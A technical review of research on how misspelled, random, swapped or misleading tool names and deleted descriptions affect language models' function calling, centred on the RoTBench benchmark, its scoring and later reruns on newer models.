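# How noisy, meaningless and misleading tool names and descriptions affect function calling in language models

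## What a tool call requires and what changing the names can test

Function calling, or tool calling, lets a language model use external software. A language model only produces text, so on its own it cannot check today's weather or send an email. The developer of an application therefore gives it a list of external functions, known as tools, along with the user's request. When a tool suits the request, the model writes a structured message with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then answers the user. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes this loop for the company's own models, and other developers' systems follow much the same pattern.

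The model sees only a written account of what a tool does, not the code behind it, and some of these accounts are written more carefully than others. To test how models use this text, researchers misspell the tool names, replace them with random strings, move them onto the wrong tools or remove the descriptions, and then count how many more calls go wrong. They want to know whether a model works out what each tool does from the documentation or just picks the name with a familiar word in it.

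### One tool, one call, three jobs

The text that defines a tool for the model is its schema. Here is a schema for a weather tool with two parameters, a little simpler than the format in OpenAI's guide:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Reports present temperature and sky conditions for one place.",
  "parameters": {
    "location": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Town and country, such as Lima, Peru"
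    },
    "units": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
      "description": "Scale for the temperature"
    }
  }
}
```

If a user asks how warm it is in Oslo, in Celsius, the model should write this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": {"location": "Oslo, Norway", "units": "celsius"}
}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an application connect to tools on many independently run servers, uses the same parts. Its specification page, *Tools* (2026), defines a tool by a name, a description and an input schema, plus a few optional fields such as a display title. An application usually loads several tools at once, and the tools given to the model for one request are called the candidate list.

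To write a call, the model has to choose the right tool from the candidate list, copy that tool's name exactly, and fill the parameters with the right values. The name has to be exact because the software that receives the call compares strings. Under the MCP specification, names should be treated as case-sensitive, so a model that writes `Get_Weather` for `get_weather` may get back an "Unknown tool" error. This error is classed there among those that models are less likely to be able to fix.

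Benchmarks differ in how well they separate these jobs. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which among other things renames a weather tool "ABC", gives a model the point for tool selection only if the name it writes exactly matches the correct one. A model that picks the right tool but gets one letter of its name wrong scores zero, the same as a model that picks the email tool. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses a finer sequence of checks: whether there is a call, whether its format is valid, whether the name belongs to any known tool, whether that tool is the right one, and finally whether the arguments are present and correct. It can also trace a wrong argument back to an earlier wrong choice of tool. This helps because a model that answers the Oslo question with `send_email` will also get the arguments wrong, and that error doesn't show how well it handles parameters.

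### A name is a label

If the developer renames `get_weather` to `ABC` in the schema, the application's code and the test's answer key, the tool still reports the weather. The right response to the Oslo question is now a call to `ABC` with the same two arguments.

In symbols, let *q* be the request, *S* the schemas in the candidate list and *f*(*q*, *S*) the call that the model writes. Let σ be a renaming that gives every tool its own new name. A model that treats names as labels satisfies

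*f*(*q*, σ(*S*)) = σ(*f*(*q*, *S*)).

Renaming tools or their parameters should change only those names in the model's call. All the tests in this field rest on this invariance principle. Ye and colleagues write that a tool's name "is essentially a label" and that the functional description governs how the tool works in practice. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to training data, replacing the names in the candidate list with random strings and making the identical replacement in the target answers.

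Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and look for cases where that effect doesn't appear. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to logical reasoning by rewriting premises into equivalent ones, for instance by changing the symbols uniformly, and checking that the model's verdict stays the same. The method needs no answer key, because if a model calls the weather tool under one set of names and the calendar tool under another, at least one of the calls is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also warn about edits that subtly change the meaning. Changing "car" to "vehicle" in a premise can break an inference, since "my vehicle has four wheels" doesn't imply that I own a car. This risk is small when tool names are replaced with random ones, and much larger when descriptions are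 rewritten.

How much a renaming can test depends on how much meaning it removes. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that work with satellite data, includes a test with a mild renaming, which replaces only the first word of each tool name with a near-synonym, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. This might cause errors in a model that had memorised the exact name, but a model that ignores descriptions altogether would still pass because the new name still contains "vegetation mask".

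### Where the principle weakens

The principle assumes that the text left after renaming still identifies the tool. OpenAI's guide recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. The equivalent test here is whether the person could pick the right tool with the names hidden. They could easily do this with the weather schema above. But when a tool is called `transform_data` and its description reads "transforms the data", the name is half of the documentation, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it.

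Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) observed both situations in *Live API-Bench*. They turned database questions into three collections of tools, then replaced every tool name with `func_N`, where N is a number, and made the parameter names uninformative too. They tested agents, which are models that make a call and use the result to choose the next step. On the collection of some 1,200 tools, each with a specific description, performance dropped by about 3%. On the two collections built around generic operations such as filtering and sorting, it dropped to nearly zero.

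Elder and colleagues think the descriptions explain the difference, and they are probably right, though the collections also differ in other ways. With the original names, the best agents completed only 15% and 17% of the generic tasks, compared with 50% of those in the well-described collection, so their scores had much less room to fall. The generic tasks also take nearly three calls each, compared with one for the others. But a 3% loss per call adds up to less than 10% over three calls, so the extra calls alone can't explain a collapse.

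The other difficulty arises when a name and a description contradict each other. In an experiment that swaps names, the description is right because the researcher changed only the name and left the code alone. In real tools, the description can be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, ran an automated checker, itself built on a language model, over 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found that 9.93% of the tools did something other than what their name, schema and description together conveyed. Some of these mismatches may be deliberate, but ordinary causes include developers changing the code and forgetting to update the documentation. A model that trusts the name over an outdated description will therefore sometimes be right. A test with swapped names measures which text a model trusts, but trusting the description is always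 correct only within that test.

### How names go wrong in practice

Milder versions of every disturbance occur in working systems, although developers rarely shuffle their tool names at random. Zheng and colleagues mention names being replaced by semi-opaque service identifiers, which mean something only inside the company that issued them. Length limits encourage developers to abbreviate names. Elder and colleagues note that GPT-4o accepted tool names of at most 64 characters. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tie each of their 22 disturbances to a bug report from a real agent framework or to a published study. In one of the reports, a user's typo ended up inside an invented tool name that matched nothing in the candidate list, which crashed the program that dispatches the calls.

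The invariance principle requires every tool to have a distinct label, so duplicate names are a separate problem. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 servers, found name collisions between 775 tools, with `search` appearing on 32 servers. Some client programs respond to a collision with an error. Others add a prefix to each name, which removes the ambiguity but also changes the names the model reads.

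Estimates of how common this is vary a lot with what people count. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, report repeated tool names for 73% of 10,831 servers, and wrong parameter meanings for 3,449 of them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random, got 195 of them to run, and found that only 0.4% of their 2,766 tools repeated both the name and the description of another. Both results can be true, because many tools share a name while few share both name and description. When two tools share a name, the description is often the only way to tell them apart.

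### Predictions for two idealised models

Two hypothetical models at opposite extremes help in interpreting the experiments. A *name reader* chooses a tool by matching the request against tool names, fills parameters by their names, and ignores every description. A *description reader* works from the descriptions of tools and parameters and treats all names as meaningless strings. By assumption, both copy perfectly and make no mistakes on the original schemas. The candidate list holds *n* tools, and a "drop" is accuracy on the original schemas minus accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points.

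| Disturbance | What happens to the weather tool | Name reader | Description reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in tool names | `get_weather` becomes `get_waethr` | Small drop while the word is recognisable, larger as more characters change | No drop |
| Random names on all tools | `get_weather` becomes `x7Kq2` | Guesses; picks the right tool 1/*n* of the time | No drop |
| Swapped names | Another tool now bears the name `get_weather` | Picks that other tool | No drop |
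| Renamed parameters | `location` and `units` become `p1` and `p2` | Right tool, but guesses which value goes where | No drop |
| Deleted descriptions | Only names and types remain | No drop | Guesses both the tool and the placing of values |

In the row for swapped names, accuracy cannot distinguish a name reader from a model that guesses blindly. If a researcher shuffles all *n* names at random, the right tool keeps its own name with probability 1/*n*, so a name reader scores 1/*n*, the same as it scores with random names and the same as blind guessing. The name-following rate does distinguish them. It is the share of conflict cases in which a model picks the tool whose name fits the request but whose description does not. The rate is 100% for a name reader, zero for a description reader and 1/*n* for a model that guesses blindly.

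Real models should fall somewhere between the extremes, and a drop in accuracy under random names is weak evidence on its own. The model may ignore descriptions, it may use both names and descriptions and have lost one of them, or it may choose the right tool and then miscopy a name such as `x7Kq2`. The last row helps separate the first two explanations because it removes the descriptions instead of changing the names. A model whose accuracy falls sharply under random names but hardly at all without descriptions looks like a name reader. If accuracy falls moderately in both cases, the model was probably using both sources. An invented name points to a copying error, which neither column predicts because both idealised readers copy perfectly.

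The table leaves out another cue, the tool's parameters. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) offered five recent models sets of tools that could all do the job and differed in a single piece of text. Parameters affected the choice of tool more strongly and consistently than tool names did. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was called `recipient_id` or `to`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool only 1–10% of the time. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, they chose that tool 35–51% of the time, closer to an even split. The likely reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the request supplied an email address. The models were probably judging from the parameters whether the tool would work.

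These are preferences between equally good tools, and they may matter less when only one candidate is right, but they still affect how to read the table. A tool that takes a `location` and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit is probably about the weather, whatever its name and even without a description. A real model can therefore beat the 1/*n* in the table without using the description, unless the researcher scrambles the parameters as well. List order can also affect the result. When the candidates differed only in their names, the models Li and colleagues tested often chose whichever came first, so if a test always lists the right tool first, a model can score well without understanding the tools.

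## RoTBench: five levels of noise in tool and parameter names

Ye and colleagues built RoTBench in 2024 to test how models handle damaged names. The benchmark repeats the same user requests with increasing damage to tool and parameter names, leaving every existing description unchanged. The models in the original experiment are long out of date, but researchers keep rerunning the test on newer ones, and their results sometimes differ on which kind of damage is worst.

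### From 105 requests to 840 test cases

The requests come from ToolEyes, an earlier benchmark that covers seven areas, including text generation, real-time search and financial transactions. Ye and colleagues drew 15 requests at random from each area and labelled the correct calls by hand. The 105 requests involve 568 tools. When Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reused RoTBench in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, they counted an average of 8.5 tools per candidate list, so a model guessing at random would pick the right tool about one time in eight.

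The undisturbed version is the Clean level. Four noisy levels derive from it:

| Level | Cases | Noise in tool names | Noise in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 105 | None | None |
| Slight | 210 | 105 cases: typo noise in half the tools, with up to a third of the characters inserted, missing or wrong | 105 cases: the same typo noise in half of each tool's parameters |
| Medium | 210 | 105 cases: half the tools get a reversed name or a random string of up to 10 characters | 105 cases: half of each tool's parameters get a reversed name or a random string of up to 5 characters |
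| Heavy | 210 | 105 cases: all tool names change places at random | 105 cases: in half the tools, a new required parameter, shuffled parameter names, or both |
| Union | 105 | One of the tool-name methods above | One of the parameter methods above, in the same case |

At the Slight level `get_weather` might become `get_weaher`, and at Medium `rehtaew_teg`. At Heavy it might end up on the email tool.

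The new required parameter at the Heavy level has a random name, and its description specifies a string of up to three characters that the model must supply. Unlike a renaming, this addition changes the correct call, so the invariance principle no longer applies. These cases test whether a model reads parameter descriptions.

RoTBench's levels differ in how many tools they change as well as in how severe the noise is. At Slight and Medium, only half the cases disturb tool names, and in those cases only half the tools change. The right tool's name therefore changes in about a quarter of the cases. At Heavy, shuffling moves nearly every name, which raises the share to about 44%. At Union it is around 60%, if each tool-name method comes up equally often. A model that picked tools perfectly by name alone would lose at most 25 points at Medium and about 44 at Heavy, so a model could rely strongly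 on names and still show only a small drop at Medium.

### Three scores in a chain

Each test case gets three scores of 0 or 1, for tool selection (TS), parameter identification (PI) and content filling (CF):

TS = I(*t* = *t̂*)

PI = TS × I(*P* = *P̂*)

CF = PI × I(*c*₁ = *ĉ*₁) × … × I(*c*ₖ = *ĉ*ₖ)

I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model writes the tool name *t*, fills the set of parameters *P*, and gives them the values *c*₁ to *c*ₖ. A hat marks the correct answer.

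If the model answers the Oslo question with `get_weather` and the right location but leaves out the units, it scores 1, 0, 0. If it includes the units but writes "fahrenheit", it scores 1, 1, 0. A wrong tool name gives 0 on all three, even if the rest of the call is sensible. The content-filling score is therefore the share of calls that are entirely correct. Judging parameter handling alone requires looking only at the calls that named the right tool.

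### Six models and three students

Ye and colleagues tested two versions each of ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 16,000 programming interfaces, and NexusRaven, a 13-billion-parameter model that writes its calls as code. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Three university students worked independently from the same tool documentation, and the last row gives their average. The figures show the percentage of cases in which the model or student chose the right tool name.

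| Model | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA v1 | 66.67 | 57.62 | 56.67 | 43.33 | 44.76 |
| ToolLLaMA v2 | 70.48 | 65.71 | 59.52 | 46.67 | 43.81 |
| NexusRaven v1 | 55.24 | 52.86 | 53.33 | 44.29 | 42.86 |
| NexusRaven v2 | 73.33 | 76.19 | 72.38 | 62.38 | 56.19 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.24 | 59.05 | 69.52 | 56.19 | 53.33 |
| GPT-4 | 80.00 | 77.14 | 84.29 | 60.00 | 58.10 |
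| Students | 88.57 | 88.57 | 88.57 | 85.71 | 85.71 |

GPT-4's score fell from 80.00 on Clean to 58.10 on Union, and the six models lost 20.3 points on average. The students lost 2.86 points, or three requests out of 105. This shows that the text left after the noise was added was enough to identify nearly all the tools, but the models failed to use it.

On average, the models lost 5 points at Slight, 4 at Medium and 18 at Heavy. The levels change different numbers of names, which explains part of this gap but probably not all of it. If the whole loss fell on cases where the right tool's name had changed, the models lost about 17 points on those cases at Medium and about 41 at Heavy. For this generation of models, a misleading name did more harm than a meaningless one. The GPT models lost points at Slight for a different reason. They tended to correct the misspelled names instead of copying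 them.

Only a minority of the errors were invented names. Over all 840 cases, GPT-4 wrote 23 names that weren't in the candidate list, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 50. Based on the scores in the table, GPT-4 failed tool selection about 230 times, so about nine in ten of its failures had another cause, presumably usually that it chose a real but wrong tool.

Even on Clean, when a model chose the wrong tool, its name was often similar to the correct one. *TL-Training* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined the Clean errors of ToolLLaMA v2 and NexusRaven v2. The chosen name and the correct one began the same way in 47% of ToolLLaMA v2's wrong choices and 35% of NexusRaven v2's. When the researchers corrected the first wrong token by hand, the model could go on to write the correct name. This is only weak evidence that the models choose by name, because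 tools with similar names also tend to do similar things.

The models got few calls right in every respect. GPT-4's content-filling score fell from 40.00 on Clean to 25.24 at Heavy, while the students' score fell from 74.29 to 68.57. Ye and colleagues checked these scores with Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. The differences between levels were significant for five of the six models (for GPT-4, *p* = 0.0003), but not for NexusRaven v1 or the students (*p* = 1.00 for the students). NexusRaven v1 never got more than 3.33% of its calls fully right, so its score had little room to fall.

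### Tool names against parameters, and later turns

Ye and colleagues found that noise in tool names did more harm than noise in parameters at all three stages, and that parameter noise hardly affected tool selection. The chained scoring exaggerates the difference at the two later stages, because choosing the wrong tool also reduces the parameter and content scores to zero. The tool-selection result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that these models could recognise a tool with oddly named parameters as long as its own name was intact.

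The scores so far are for the first call in a conversation. Ye and colleagues also scored GPT-4 on its third turn, after giving it two completed turns of interaction. Its content-filling score rose by 22.91 points on average, presumably because the earlier turns served as worked examples. But the standard deviation across the five noise levels also rose, from 8.14 to 12.56 points, and they conclude that the examples improve performance without making the model more robust.

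That conclusion holds, but the rise in the standard deviation exaggerates how much less stable GPT-4 became. Its average accuracy over the five levels also rose, from 35.5 in the first turn to about 58.4 in the third. The standard deviation was a little over a fifth of the average in both turns, so GPT-4 was about as unstable as before relative to its accuracy.

### An estimate for swapped names alone

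A Heavy score averages two very different halves. In 105 cases all the tool names change places, and in the other 105 the tool names are intact and only the parameters change. Ye and colleagues give no separate figures for GPT-4, but their finding that parameter noise hardly affects tool selection makes an estimate possible. Let *T* be GPT-4's tool-selection score with swapped names and *P* its score in the parameter half. Then

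(*T* + *P*) / 2 = 60

If *P* stayed near the Clean score of 80, *T* was about 40. If GPT-4 matched the students' 88.57 in the parameter half, *T* was 31, and if it dropped to 70 there, *T* was 50.

The paper's appendix breaks the scores down by area of use, not by type of noise, so it can't confirm the figure, though it could reveal a contradiction. The same calculation for each of the seven areas puts *T* between 20 and 53. All of these values are possible, but each is based on only 15 requests.

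Ye and colleagues provide a better check by noting that the models scored higher at Union than in the swapped-name half of Heavy. The six models averaged 49.8 on tool selection at Union, so if the remark holds for tool selection, their average with swapped names was below 49.8. The same calculation gives 34, which is consistent with the remark.

An accuracy of 40% is half of GPT-4's score on Clean, but far above the roughly 12% that a model relying only on names would get. GPT-4 must have found many tools through their descriptions or parameters and must also have followed the wrong name quite often. The calculation gives 83% for the students, who had the same text and were hardly misled.

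### How much weight the scores can bear

With 105 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way for a score near 80% and about 9 for a score near 60%. The levels with 210 cases use each request twice, so they provide less information than 210 separate requests would. GPT-4's 22-point loss at Union is well outside these margins, but its 4-point gain at Medium could easily be due to chance.

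The results by area are even less reliable. On the 15 requests that involve operating applications, ToolLLaMA v1 got six calls fully right with Union noise and three without it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the short candidate lists in that area, but the difference is only three requests.

The answer key also limits the scores. On Clean, which has no noise, the students chose a different tool from the one in the key on about one request in nine. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample RoTBench prompt that shows how this can happen. The user asks for a Japanese translation of "See you later", and the candidate tools include `get_translation_nllb` and `get_translation_baidu`. The expected call uses the first, but the second looks just as suitable.

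*ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reproduced many tool-use benchmarks, including RoTBench, and attributes at least 10% of the failures it examined to inaccurate information in the benchmarks themselves. That figure covers all the benchmarks, so RoTBench's share may be higher or lower. Faulty reference answers lower scores at every noise level, so they should distort the absolute scores more than the drops between levels.

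A more basic gap is that RoTBench never removes or rewrites a description. Ye and colleagues justify this by saying that models understand tools mainly through their names and much less through documentation. Their results are consistent with this claim but can't establish it without a matching test of damaged descriptions.

### Four newer small models, and a different order

Lee and colleagues ran four small open models through all five levels. Their paper proposes giving tools new names that suit the model, but the scores below are for the benchmark's own names. They show tool selection on the first call, in per cent:

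| Model | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 21.9 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 47.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 46.7 |

Qwen2.5-3B scores so low on Clean that its results are of little use for measuring the effect of noise. The other three models show a similar pattern to one another, which differs from the 2024 results. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 points with typos and 26 with reversed and random names, but fewer than 10 at Heavy, the level with swapped names.

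Lee and colleagues explain the order by arguing that swapped names, even on the wrong tools, still look plausible as tool names, unlike random strings. But it isn't obvious why a plausible name should help when it is wrong, since a model that follows it picks the wrong tool and scores zero. To score, the model has to recognise the right tool from its description or parameters and then output its name, even though that name suggests a different tool.

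Random names are probably the worst here because they are hard to copy as well as meaningless. A swapped name consists of ordinary words that a small model can easily reproduce, while a random string has to be copied character by character. A model scores zero if it identifies the right tool but miscopies its name, or if it falls back on an invented name, which Lee and colleagues describe as a common failure in small models.

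The size of the drop also suggests that lost meaning is not the only cause. At Medium, the right tool's name changes in only about a quarter of the cases. If Llama 3.1 8B had failed all of those and done as well as usual on the rest, it would have scored about 44%, but it scored 31.9%. The strange strings must have lowered its accuracy even where the right tool kept its name, perhaps by disrupting the format of the answer.

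Format affected some of these models. Lee and colleagues also tried constrained decoding, which blocks any output token that would lead to a name outside the candidate list. In this test, it also enforced the answer's format. On Clean, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 78.1% and Qwen2.5-3B from 12.4% to 65.7%, so many of their original failures were unusable answers rather than wrong choices. *TL-Training* reports 80.00% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same Clean cases. The two Llama models gained only about 7 points from the constraint on Clean, so format explains less of their low scores there. It is unclear whether format explains their losses at Slight and Medium.

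### Closed models

On the Clean level, Lee and colleagues measured 79.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, 82.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 83.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These 2025 models score at most about 3 points higher than the GPT-4 that Ye and colleagues tested, and all still score below the students. Since closed models have improved a great deal on other tests since then, scores on Clean probably can't go much above 85%.

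Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested closed models on the noisy levels too, but they report one figure for all five levels together:

| Model | Tool selection, all levels (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.72 |

GPT-4's average in the original experiment was about 72, so GPT-4o did somewhat better. The rest of the ranking is odd, because the newest models come last. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 53.62 is far below its 82.9 on Clean, but noise may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different research groups. Other results from Ye, Jiang and colleagues also suggest that something other than noise is involved. Claude Sonnet 4, last in this table, had the best scores of all the models they tested on both ToolHop, a set of multi-step questions, and τ-bench, which simulates customer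 service. Qwen3-32B scored 73.24% on RoTBench when it answered directly and 53.90% when it reasoned first.

A possible explanation is that stronger models and reasoning models more often make a sensible first call that the answer key doesn't list, or format their answer in a way the scoring program rejects. Without separate scores for Clean, the figures can't show how much noise lowered any of these models' scores.

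### The latest rerun by level

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, report separate scores for each noise level, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They count only calls that are entirely correct, so their scores are comparable with the content-filling scores, not the tool-selection scores. They also ran every case again with neutral tool names such as `function_01`, applying the same kinds of noise to those names. They had trained the 9B model in the table to rely less on names, while the other two models are the standard released versions.

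| Model | Tool names | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | original | 39.0 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | neutral | 33.3 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | original | 53.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | neutral | 42.9 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | original | 57.1 | 55.2 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 43.8 |
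| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | neutral | 46.7 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 48.6 |

The margins of error are wide, up to 9.5 points for Clean and Union and about 6 or 7 for the other levels. With the original names, Heavy and Union are again the worst levels for all three models, as in 2024. Qwen2.5-3B appears in both reruns. In this rerun it got 39.0% of Clean calls entirely right, which requires choosing the right tool, but in the earlier one Lee and colleagues found that it named the right tool in only 12.4% of cases. A difference of at least 26.6 points must therefore come from the prompt, the output format or another part of the set-up. The unusual order in the earlier rerun may depend partly on how Lee and colleagues ran the models, although that explanation is less convincing for the two Llama models.

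Neutral names lowered accuracy on Clean, by 10 points for Qwen3.5-4B, because the models lost a useful clue, but raised it by about the same amount at Heavy. Tajdini and colleagues explain that shuffling meaningless names can't mislead a model, which has to rely on the descriptions instead. With neutral names, the two untrained models did about as well at Heavy as on Clean, even though half the Heavy cases still altered parameters. This supports the assumption behind the estimate for GPT-4, that the Heavy level lowers accuracy mainly by swapping tool names.

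The result at Medium noise was less expected. With neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 42.9% on Clean to 26.7% at Medium, even though its tool names were already meaningless. Noise in the parameters may explain part of the drop. The model may also have miscopied tool names, since `function_01` is much easier to reproduce than a random string. Neither Qwen2.5-3B nor the trained 9B model showed a comparable drop, so if miscopying is the cause, copying is much harder for some models than for others.

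## Misspelled names: copying against correcting

Models can understand a misspelled tool name and still fail to copy it exactly. On RoTBench, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did worse with typos than with reversed and random names, although a misspelled name makes the tool's purpose much easier to recognize. They often chose the right tool but corrected the spelling of its name, so the name they wrote matched nothing in the candidate list.

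### From `predOict_aTge` to `predict_age`

In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user asks for the ages of Maria, Juan and Carlos to be predicted. The candidate list contains a tool called `predOict_aTge`, described as predicting people's ages from their names. GPT-3.5-turbo chooses the right tool but writes its name as `predict_age`. No tool has that name, so the call scores zero.

GPT-4 did the same with `get_activty_by_ye`, which it wrote as `get_activity_by_type`. This takes more than spelling correction, since "ye" could stand for many words. The description mentions finding an activity "with a given type", so GPT-4 may have taken the missing word from there, or it may have known the name from its training data. Models also corrected parameter names. GPT-3.5-turbo turned `Nommands` into `commands`, and GPT-4 turned `ymbols` into `symbols`.

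Ye and colleagues attribute 33.72% of GPT-3.5-turbo's tool-selection errors at the Slight level, the one with typos, to the model correcting a misspelled tool name, and 29.17% of GPT-4's. From the two models' scores, that works out to 29 of 86 errors and 14 of 48. If the corrected names had counted as right, GPT-3.5-turbo would have scored 72.9% instead of 59.05%, and GPT-4 83.8% instead of 77.14%. Without noise, they scored 75.24% and 80.00%, so corrections account for most of GPT-3.5-turbo's loss, and GPT-4 would have scored higher with typos than without noise.

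The models had few opportunities to make this error, because the right tool's name is misspelled in only about 52 of the 210 Slight cases. If all the corrections fell in those cases, GPT-3.5-turbo corrected the name in more than half of them and GPT-4 in a little over a quarter.

A model can understand a misspelled name without correcting it. The typos didn't reduce NexusRaven v2's performance, and it didn't invent a name in any of the 840 test cases.

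### Why a familiar spelling gets in the way

A likely explanation is that a language model produces a name in small pieces, called tokens, and at each step favours the pieces that its training and the preceding text make probable. After the letters "pred", copying the name from the prompt requires a capital O, but training on ordinary code makes "predict" a probable continuation. A random name such as `x7Kq2` has no familiar spelling to compete with it, so a model that has picked the right tool only has to copy the name.

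That copying seems to be easy for strong models. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few and once none. Random names may still be hard for the small models in the RoTBench reruns.

Some evidence also suggests that models repair typos internally. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified neurons and attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that help a model recover the intended word. This repair is useful for understanding a misspelled request but may interfere when the model has to reproduce the misspelling.

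In the closest experiment on copying, which used images, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems to transcribe pages in which about 5% of the characters had been altered (*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*). In English, scrambling the letters inside words ("sdanartd" for "standard") raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 3.31 percentage points, while replacing whole words with random letters raised it by 1.33. Part of this gap arose because scrambling affected 7.3% of the words and random replacement only 4.1%, but a smaller gap remains after adjusting for that. The same model rewrote an altered word only when its internal representation of the word stayed close to that of the original.

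Gemini 3 Flash turned none of the scrambled English words back into the originals, which suggests that a model can be capable without correcting misspellings. The parallel with tool names is loose, because reading letters from a picture is a different task from copying text in a prompt.

It is unclear how far current models still correct misspelled tool names. The two GPT models from 2024 are the only ones that were clearly harmed more by typos than by meaningless names. Meaningless names did more harm to most of the small models in later reruns, and no rerun gives separate typo scores for recent closed models. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which tests agents on long, realistic tasks, found that leading models rarely called tools that didn't exist. But those tools had ordinary names, so the result doesn't show what the same models would do with a misspelled name like `predOict_aTge`.

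### Invented names without any typos

Small models also write names that aren't in the candidate list when every name in it is spelled correctly. Lee and colleagues think the cause is similar: the model falls back on the name it would expect such a tool to have. They sort wrong choices of tool into three types:

- In a *schema misalignment error*, the model writes a plausible name that no tool in the list has.
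- In a *functional confusion error*, it picks a real tool that does something similar to the right one, such as `send_sms` for a request to send an email.
- In a *context understanding error*, it picks a real tool that has little to do with the request, such as `create_user` when the user wants to delete an account.

They then renamed the tools to fit the model's naming habits and counted the errors again. For Llama 3.1 8B on MetaTool, a benchmark of choosing among 199 tools, schema misalignment errors fell by 80.0%, functional confusion by 24.0% and context understanding errors by 18.8%. Because the descriptions stayed the same, this is good evidence that unfamiliar names cause many schema misalignment errors.

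But the 80% figure may cover more than invented names. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort the errors, using instructions that define schema misalignment more broadly than the paper does. The instructions include cases where the tested model chose a tool whose name resembles the correct one, even if that tool was on the list. Some of the errors that disappeared may therefore have come from confusing real tools with similar names. On τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, the tested model's schema misalignment errors fell only from 115 to 98, or about 15%.

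Other invented names are unrelated to naming habits. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 tasks with two to four candidate tools each and varied how long the model reasoned before answering. With no reasoning, it invented a name in 3.0% of tasks and chose the wrong real tool in 30.5%. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it invented a name in 18.0%. In one of these tasks, it answered a weather request by calling `photosynthesis.process`, which is very unlikely to be a corrected or more familiar version of any weather tool's name.

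Software that checks calls before running them doesn't need to distinguish these cases. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) puts a near-miss such as `read_files` in the same class as a fabrication such as `wipe_disk`, because looking up the name in the list of tools exposes both. Unlike a fabrication, though, a near-miss suggests that the model chose the right tool but got its name wrong.

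### Matching the name afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried replacing each invented name with the nearest name in the candidate list, a repair that would make sense if most invented names were near-misses. One version looked for shared words, and the other used a model that represents tools as points in space and picks the closest. Neither version changed a name that was already in the list, even when it was the wrong tool.

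The table compares the shared-word version with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would lead to a name outside the list. The first three columns of figures give tool selection on RoTBench without noise. The last two give accuracy on MetaTool requests that no candidate can handle, so the right answer is "None". All figures are percentages.

| Model | RoTBench, unaided | Nearest name | Constrained | "None" cases, unaided | "None" cases, constrained |
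|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 14.3 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 49.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 56.2 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 58.1 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 66.2 |

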